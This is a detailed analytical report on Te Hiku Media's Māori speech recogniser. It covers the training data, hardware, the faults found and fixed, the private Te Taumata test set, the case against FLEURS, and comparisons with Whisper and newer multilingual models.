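The training data grew from about 400 hours for the early Māori model to 5,000 hours. NVIDIA's *stt en conformer transducer large*, an English model of the same size, trained on about 24,000 hours. Te Hiku has not published how much of its 5,000 hours is Māori, how much comes from native speakers or how much is artificial. According to Lee, its platform holds about 1,000 hours of native speakers, which would make up only a fifth of the total if the team used all of them.

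The staff transcribed some of the archive themselves. They began without agreed spelling rules, then wrote guidelines on spelling, numbers and where to divide the audio. One person now transcribes each recording and a senior language expert reviews it. If that took four hours for each hour of audio, 5,000 hours of audio would take 20,000 hours of work, or about four years for three people working full time. So some of the audio probably already had text, or a machine draft that people corrected.

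The team has not published the training time, the number of runs or the settings either. In the checklist attached to their paper, Duncan and colleagues mark the questions about experimental settings and computing as not applicable, since the paper is mainly about a test set. They also say that the data and models belong to Te Hiku and are not public. Keeping the recordings private follows from the promise to contributors, but publishing the hours of computing would reveal nothing about any speaker and would help other communities plan their budgets.

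### The machine in Kaitāia

The team trained the 2018 model on a machine rented from Amazon. By April 2022 Te Hiku had bought its own at a 50 percent discount, and Mahelona told the Pulitzer Center that it was "just sitting on a rack in Kaitaia, of all places". Lee later wrote on NVIDIA's blog that the station's run-down building housed eight of the company's A100 graphics processors. This is probably the same machine, though neither account includes the price or identifies who gave the discount. In *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer*, a blog post about a talk by Jones, kriskrug mentions "GPU support" from NVIDIA but gives no details.

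Renting eight of the older V100 processors from Amazon cost about $17,600 for a 30-day month at the standard 2017 price. An owner pays the purchase price once, and each extra training run then costs electricity and staff time. That matters when a model has an unexpected fault and the team has to train it again. Owners also have to cool and repair the machine, which ages even when idle.

A local machine also lets Te Hiku train without copying its recordings to an overseas company's computers, which is consistent with its refusal to store them on YouTube. Māori-language researchers at the University of Waikato accepted tighter hardware limits to keep their work local. They ran most of their experiments with large text models on consumer graphics cards in Hamilton, so they could adapt existing models but not train new ones from scratch. Te Hiku's 120-million-parameter speech recogniser is far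 smaller than those models, so the same cards might have been able to train it, but much more slowly.

Mahelona gives NeMo much of the credit, telling Lee that it "enabled our ASR models to be bilingual and added automatic punctuation". NeMo gave a small team a modern design that it didn't have to program from scratch, but the toolkit alone does not produce bilingual output or punctuation. NVIDIA's English model, which uses the same toolkit, outputs only lower-case letters, spaces and apostrophes. Te Hiku's punctuation must have come from punctuated transcripts or a separate punctuation program, and the bilingual output depended on recordings in both languages. Lee's post is publicity for NVIDIA's products and doesn't compare NeMo with other toolkits. It is good evidence of what Te Hiku used and of Mahelona's opinion, but it doesn't show that another toolkit would have done worse.

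### Missing speakers and the northern *wh*

Leoni and colleagues describe a fault the team had to fix in the bilingual model. When a second person began to speak in an interview, the transcript often left out their words. The text resumed if the first speaker spoke again.

The team did not publish a cause, but one may be that each volunteer recording contained a single person reading a prompt, so the network had few examples of a new voice starting partway through. NVIDIA also says that live speech recognisers tend to favour particular speakers.

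The data specialists first built a 60-minute test from *Ngā Take o Te Taitokerau*, a radio news programme. Each segment lasts about four minutes and usually has a presenter and two interview clips, so the speaker changes several times. The specialists prepared both the full segments and pieces cut to under 60 seconds, the maximum clip length the team uses in training. For both lengths, they compared the model's transcript with a corrected one to see whether text disappeared in short clips as well as long ones.

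The engineers made training examples for the network by joining clips from different speakers and joining their transcripts in the same order. This method needs no new recording or transcription. However, joined clips lack the interruptions and overlapping speech of a real conversation, so they cover only part of the problem.

While preparing the test, the specialists noticed that the model also struggled with long numbers. These are rare in the training data, and some transcripts had spaces after the commas, as in "1, 000, 000". The team suspected that this spacing made byte pair encoding split the same kind of number in different ways.

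The next version handled speaker changes better and had a lower word error rate, but the language specialists found new spelling errors in its transcripts. Many native speakers in the Far North pronounce *wh* as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the standard spelling keeps the *wh*. Unlike earlier versions, the new one spelled such words correctly only some of the time, and it turned *whakamua* into the meaningless *haka mua*. It also confused *ko* and *kua* more often than before.

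The team decided that the *ko* and *kua* errors could wait, because either word can leave the sentence grammatical and the specialists did not expect the mistake to upset Māori speakers. They held back the release over the *wh* error. Te Hiku answers to its five iwi, and a model that misspells words spoken with their pronunciation does not serve them well. An average error rate can hide this problem, because better results for other speakers can outweigh new mistakes for northern ones.

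This order reflected a judgement about whom the software should serve, and a different aim could reverse it. A reader will notice that *haka mua* is wrong but may accept *ko* in place of *kua* without checking the audio, so the grammatical error could be more harmful for a historian who relies on the transcripts.

The team suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English it had added to the training data. English words such as *happy* link the "h" sound to the letter *h*, and the added English may have weakened the link between that sound and *wh* in northern Māori. To restore the balance, the team added about 90 hours from the volunteer collection, which includes speakers from many regions, and more than 500 hours of synthetic code-switching. After retraining, the fault had lessened enough for the specialists to approve the release, and the word error rate had fallen again.

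The explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it without isolating the cause. At 150 words a minute, 930 hours of English contain about 8.4 million words. If one in twenty starts with an "h" sound, there are about 420,000 examples. Ninety hours of Māori at the same speed contain about 810,000 words, and only a small share of them would be *wh* words with a northern pronunciation. The new Māori data therefore can't have worked by outnumbering the English examples. It may have helped the network learn to treat the sound differently in each language, as may the code-switched examples, which put both languages in one clip.

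The joined-speaker clips or chance differences between training runs could also have contributed to the fault. To find out, the team would have to train one version without the added English, another with only the 90 hours of Māori and a third with only the synthetic data. Its own machine makes such tests affordable, but they take staff time, and the team already had a model it could release. Other developers can copy the remedy, but it may not need both parts to work.

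### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Te Hiku does not appear to have announced a new recognition model or training machine since the 2024 papers. Something for the People's December 2025 interview, *Peter-Lucas Jones*, still gives an accuracy of "over 90%". In May 2026, Telkom University repeated the older published figures and described Te Hiku as having "released the model" under its guardianship licence. In practice, outside developers send recordings to the Papa Reo service and receive text back. NZILBB's *Papa Reo*, a free program for connecting to the service, requires an access token and handles both Māori and New Zealand English.

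Newer work has gone into other uses of the technology. In August 2025 the University of Auckland announced a tool to help people pronounce Māori, which its researchers are developing with Te Hiku (*AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost*, 2025). Researchers on the MBIE-funded climate project also plan to build on the bilingual recogniser.

A current NVIDIA model still combines Fast Conformer with a transducer, but has 600 million parameters, five times as many as Te Hiku's. NeMo also now includes a model for conversations that runs a separate copy for each speaker, so it can transcribe people who talk at the same time. A model can't learn to do this from joined clips alone, but running separate copies takes more computing power for each extra speaker and requires another program to work out who is speaking when.

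## How accurate the system is, and on what speech

The best-known figures for Te Hiku's recogniser come from NVIDIA's blog, where Lee reports 92 percent accuracy for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. On the usual reading, those are word error rates of 8 and 18 percent, so the system makes more than twice as many mistakes when speakers switch languages. Lee does not name the recordings behind either figure. The team has given other error rates since 2018:

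| Date | Model | Test speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First Māori model (DeepSpeech) | Volunteers reading prepared sentences | 14.0% | The team's account of the training |
| After 2018 | DeepSpeech online service | Not named | About 10% | Mozilla forum thread |
| Up to 2024 | Successive versions | Te Taumata, the team's own test set | 27%, falling to 10% | Leoni and colleagues; Duncan and colleagues |
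| By 2024 | NeMo models, Māori speech | Not named | 8% (92% accuracy) | Lee |
| By 2024 | NeMo models, bilingual speech | Not named | 18% (82% accuracy) | Lee |

Accuracy in the table improves, drops sharply because the test changed, and then recovers. The volunteers in 2018 read prompts, many of which were already included in the model's training data, while Te Taumata consists mainly of interviews and conversation. If the "first iteration" that scored 27 percent was the 2018 model, its errors roughly doubled on natural speech.

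The later figures don't fit together either. Te Taumata contains about 4.4 hours of Māori, 4.2 hours of code-switching and 1.9 hours of New Zealand English. A model with error rates of 8 percent on the Māori and 18 percent on the code-switching would have an overall error rate of about 10.6 percent even if it got every English word right, and any English mistakes would raise that rate. The published 10 percent probably covers only the Māori parts, or Lee's figures come from another version or other recordings. Leoni and colleagues write that the test measures performance "on te reo Māori", which favours the first explanation.

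The fall in the error rate from 27 to 10 percent is the most informative of these results, because the team measured both figures on the same test set. The recordings in Te Taumata average about 140 words a minute, so an hour of speech has roughly 8,500 words. A person correcting the transcript of that hour would have about 2,300 mistakes to fix at 27 percent and about 850 at 10 percent.

### Te Taumata

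The Te Taumata test has 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers. Te Hiku's language specialists picked the speakers from the archive, using what they knew of the people and their families, and divided the test by kind of speech to see how a model did on each.

| Part | Speakers | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Native Sound | 4, born before 1930 | Elders who learned Māori at home, mostly without the influence of English |
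| First-language contemporary | 6 | Mostly people under 40 who learned Māori as children, many in immersion schools |
| Second-language contemporary | 6 | People who learned later, usually in university or community courses |
| Bilingual | 13 | Meetings and gatherings where people switch languages |
| New Zealand English | 8 | Speakers with what the team calls "true Kiwi accents" |

Duncan and colleagues mention six contemporary speakers, three men and three women, but don't say whether that number applies to each group. If it does, the counts add up to the total of 37, and by subtraction the four elders are three men and one woman.

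The team ranks Native Sound first because it wants the software to help restore that generation's speech, which it hopes learners will take as their model. Some of the four had careers in education, broadcasting or politics, and others spoke the more informal language of the home. They talk about their childhoods, forgotten plants that eased pain, and going overseas to war.

Bilingual speech was the hardest to find. The specialists concluded that real code-switching happens only in speech, and the best source was community gatherings, where men do most of the formal speaking. Men account for about 3.2 of the 4.2 hours. A model could therefore do worse on women who switch languages and still score almost as well overall.

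How the specialists divided the recordings also affects the results. Elders speak slowly, and software may treat a long pause as the end of a sentence, so the transcribers kept each complete thought together. Many other items are only one or two words long, such as *āe* ("yes") in reply to a question. The charts give an "average" word error rate, but the team does not explain whether it averaged over words or over items. Suppose a model gets a ten-word sentence right and misses a single *āe*. Its error rate is 9 percent over all eleven words, but 50 percent if the rates for the two items are averaged.

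The Native Sound score also comes from only four elders, so a new version that happens to suit one of them may raise the score without being better at elders' speech in general. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that all the Māori in the test leans towards the dialect of the Far North, so the scores are a weaker guide to how well the system handles speakers from other regions.

The team also uses Te Taumata to compare each proposed model with the existing one before a release. That makes it partly a validation set, so some of the measured gain may come from choosing models that happen to suit these recordings. The team does not say whether it kept other recordings of the same 37 people out of the training data.

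Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's control over its recordings. This also prevents rivals from training on the answers. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 10 percent figure, though the team reports that other developers of Māori speech recognition have approached it to share tools and tests.

### The case against FLEURS

The usual public test of Māori speech recognition is FLEURS. Its makers took 2,009 sentences from FLoRes-101, a collection of Wikipedia sentences professionally translated into 101 languages, and recorded people reading the translations aloud. Te Hiku's specialists marked the Māori part as they would a student's work and found it poor.

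The translations often follow English grammar and contain mistakes typical of beginners and intermediate learners. A translator used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight, for heavy traffic; a fluent speaker might choose *kūkā*. Some macrons are wrong, as in *ēngari* for *engari*. Māori people appear in only four sentences, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

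FLEURS also has little variety. Its 1,211 recordings cover only 421 different sentences, and the team could distinguish just four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. FLEURS has 2,033 different words, compared with 6,402 in Te Taumata.

Misread sentences distort the scores most directly. One begins *I ētahi wā ka tino hiahia te kaiako kia haere ōna ākonga ki tōna taha*, but according to Duncan and colleagues, the reader says *E ētahi wā kia tino haehae kē kaiako ki haere ōna ākonga ki tōna taha*. Five of the fifteen words differ. A recogniser that transcribed the reader exactly would get an error rate of 33 percent on this passage, while one that produced the intended sentence regardless of the sound could get an error rate of zero. Wrong macrons have a similar effect, since a recogniser can be marked wrong for spelling *engari* correctly.

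The faulty sentences the team found in FLEURS are strong evidence that a low error rate on it doesn't guarantee good Māori. But the team gives examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how much the faults raise the scores. They matter less when comparing two models on the same recordings, since both are tested on the same bad sentences. Even then, a model trained on the FLEURS training recordings can learn the habits of its translators and readers, which gives it an advantage over one trained on a community's own speech.

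### Better on elders, worse on FLEURS

The team tested versions of its model from June 2023 and May 2024 alongside OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, a model that recognises about 1,100 languages. It ran the downloadable versions of Whisper on both Te Taumata and FLEURS, but OpenAI's online service only on FLEURS, presumably because testing the service on Te Taumata would have meant sending the elders' voices to OpenAI.

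In their discussion of the results, Duncan and colleagues focus on how Te Hiku's own model changed and do not quantify its lead over the others. In RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), Jones said in Māori that Te Hiku's tools recognised the language better than those of the big technology companies. Jones repeated the 92 percent figure but did not name a test.

Te Hiku's model became more accurate on Native Sound, slightly less accurate on the first-language contemporary and bilingual parts, and less accurate on FLEURS. The team accepted the small losses because its community prioritizes native speech. The team suggested that the model did worse on FLEURS because that test contains no speech like the elders', and took this as further proof that the test was unsuitable.

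The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. The faults in FLEURS were the same for both versions, so they explain why a score was poor more easily than why it fell. They would explain the fall if the newer model followed the sound more closely, writing *haehae* where the older one guessed *hiahia*, but the team gives no examples of this.

A simpler explanation is that the model had become more specialised. Data and decisions that favour elders' conversation may do little to help it recognise people reading formal text about foreign places, and may even make it worse at this. The losses on first-language contemporary speakers support this explanation. Bad translations can't have caused those losses, because Te Hiku chose the speakers and checked their transcripts itself. The explanation fits less well with the team's report of no loss on second-language speakers, who might be expected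 to resemble the FLEURS readers most closely.

Even if FLEURS is a bad target for Te Hiku, a worse result on it can still be a useful warning. The specialists could separate the two explanations by correcting the texts for the two readers with good pronunciation and running both versions of the model again. If the newer model still did worse, specialisation would be the likely cause. The difference matters little to someone transcribing elders from the Far North, but it would matter to a broadcaster captioning young presenters who read international news.

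### Whisper and the team's refusal to use it

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 and described it as a free foundation for "building useful applications" and for research. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is 0.2 percent of the total, but more than four times what volunteers recorded in Te Hiku's ten-day campaign. The collection was too large for anyone to listen to in full, so the Māori figure presumably depends on automatic labelling and may include speech in other languages.

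Mahelona and three colleagues responded in early 2023 with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They called a single model for many languages "ground-breaking" and asked why it had drawn so much less public criticism than image generators that copy artists' work. Their main questions about Whisper and FLEURS were where the developers got their Indigenous data and "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

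The team also fine-tuned Whisper (trained the existing model further) on Māori and New Zealand English recordings that it manages under the Kaitiakitanga licence. The word error rate improved significantly, according to Best of AI's *openais whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a machine-written summary of the essay that gives no figures. The fine-tuned model also produced punctuation and followed the speakers' exact words more closely.

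The team nevertheless said it would not use such a model in its services. Fine-tuning adjusts what a model has already learned, so a product built on Whisper would still depend on recordings that OpenAI used without asking. The people in those recordings were never promised the control over their speech that Te Hiku promises its own contributors. The team also feared that tools outsiders built from scraped data could harm Indigenous languages.

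The experiment weakens any purely technical case for training from scratch, since it suggests that a small team could get a useful Māori recogniser by adapting someone else's. It does not show whether Te Hiku loses accuracy by refusing to use Whisper. To find out, the team would need to compare the fine-tuned Whisper with its own model, trained on the same recordings, on the same test. If the fine-tuned Whisper made fewer mistakes, Te Hiku's users would be accepting some extra mistakes in return for a tool whose data has a known origin.

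Someone who puts access first could reply that Whisper is free and already exists, and that refusing to use it does not give anyone back their recordings. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed instead that OpenAI ask Māori how it may use their data and, in the meantime, retrain the models without the language. Someone pointed out in reply that the page was for an English-only version of Whisper. Removing Māori would respect the objection to taking the data, but it would leave people who rely on Whisper without Māori support.

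### Newer multilingual models

Whisper remains weak in Māori on the public test. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, a page advertising the company's own recogniser, gives these word error rates on the Māori part of FLEURS:

| Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 15.6% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 36.5% |
| Google Gemini Flash 2 | 42.3% |
| Deepgram Nova 2 | 99.9% |

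The advertising text on the same page gives Scribe a 3.1 percent error rate on FLEURS, a fifth of the 15.6 percent in the company's own table. The 3.1 percent may be for another language. The 15.6 percent cannot be compared with Te Hiku's 10 percent, which comes from Te Taumata, but it does show that a commercial system can make less than half as many errors as Whisper on the same Māori recordings.

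Meta's successor to MMS covers more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) lists Māori among the languages for which Meta had between 10 and 50 hours of labelled speech, at most a hundredth of the 5,000 hours of Māori and English that Te Hiku used. Meta made up for this by first training the model on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. The largest version got 5.6 percent of characters wrong on average across the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper also covers, which include Māori. Whisper large-v3 averaged 22.6 percent, and Meta's model was more accurate in 65 of the 81 languages.

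Those averages do not give an error rate for Māori. The closest figure is the average for 239 Austronesian languages, the family that includes Māori, where the model got 5.1 percent of characters wrong. The share of wrong words would be higher, about 19 percent for four-letter words if the errors were random. Because Meta released the model openly, Te Hiku could run it on Te Taumata in Kaitāia without giving anyone the recordings. That would be the most useful comparison now, since the competing systems in the team's published tests date from 2023 or earlier.

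Better multilingual models do not always include Māori. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model has the lowest average error rate among comparable systems across 60 languages on FLEURS, but Māori is not one of the 60.

Mixed speech causes a further problem, because a multilingual model may have to identify the language being spoken. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper on nine and a half minutes of an interview with an older Chinese New Zealander. The speakers used mostly English, with some Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori. Whisper predicts the main language from the first 30 seconds, and six of the eight versions identified it as Māori.

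Whisper's wrong guess that the interview was in Māori lowered the error rate for one version of the model and raised it for another. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 12.1 percent when it treated the interview as Māori and 30.1 percent when the researchers told it to expect English. The small version had an error rate of 40.7 percent when it chose Māori and 26.0 percent with the English setting. Even the best result included failures in the Chinese passages that the overall error rate does not show. One recording of one speaker does not measure how well Whisper transcribes Māori, but it supports Te Hiku's decision to test code-switching and New Zealand accents separately.

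### Trials outside Te Hiku

Independent tests on other archives' recordings could show how accurate the system is on a wider range of speech. The University of Auckland's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound arranged such a test with Te Hiku. The university's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* describes a plan for staff to run a sample of recordings through the software and compare the output with human transcripts. The sample would include other regional dialects, recordings of varying quality, *waiata* (songs) and *mōteatea* (traditional chants), which would test the system well beyond the northern interviews on which it has done best. The archive intended to share the results with other libraries and museums, but it does not appear to have published any error rates.

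Ngā Taonga, the national sound and film archive, has also tried the transcription tool. Honiana Love, the archive's chief executive, said in RNZ's 2024 announcement that staff had seen the tool's value for cataloguing and for answering families' requests for transcripts. Love gave no accuracy figure, but the statement is still useful evidence that archivists who handle old Māori recordings found the drafts worth having, though mistakes matter less in a catalogue entry than in a published transcript.

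The announced agreement lets Te Hiku use old RNZ broadcasts to improve its tools, starting with a selection that is already public. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings or rebroadcast them without permission. The partners also agreed to review whether the tools handle dialects better and transcribe accurately, particularly names that people no longer use. Such names are hard to transcribe because they rarely appear in training data and the surrounding words give little help. No results of the review seem to be public. To test the tools fairly, the partners would have to keep some of the broadcasts out of training, including all the recordings of some speakers.
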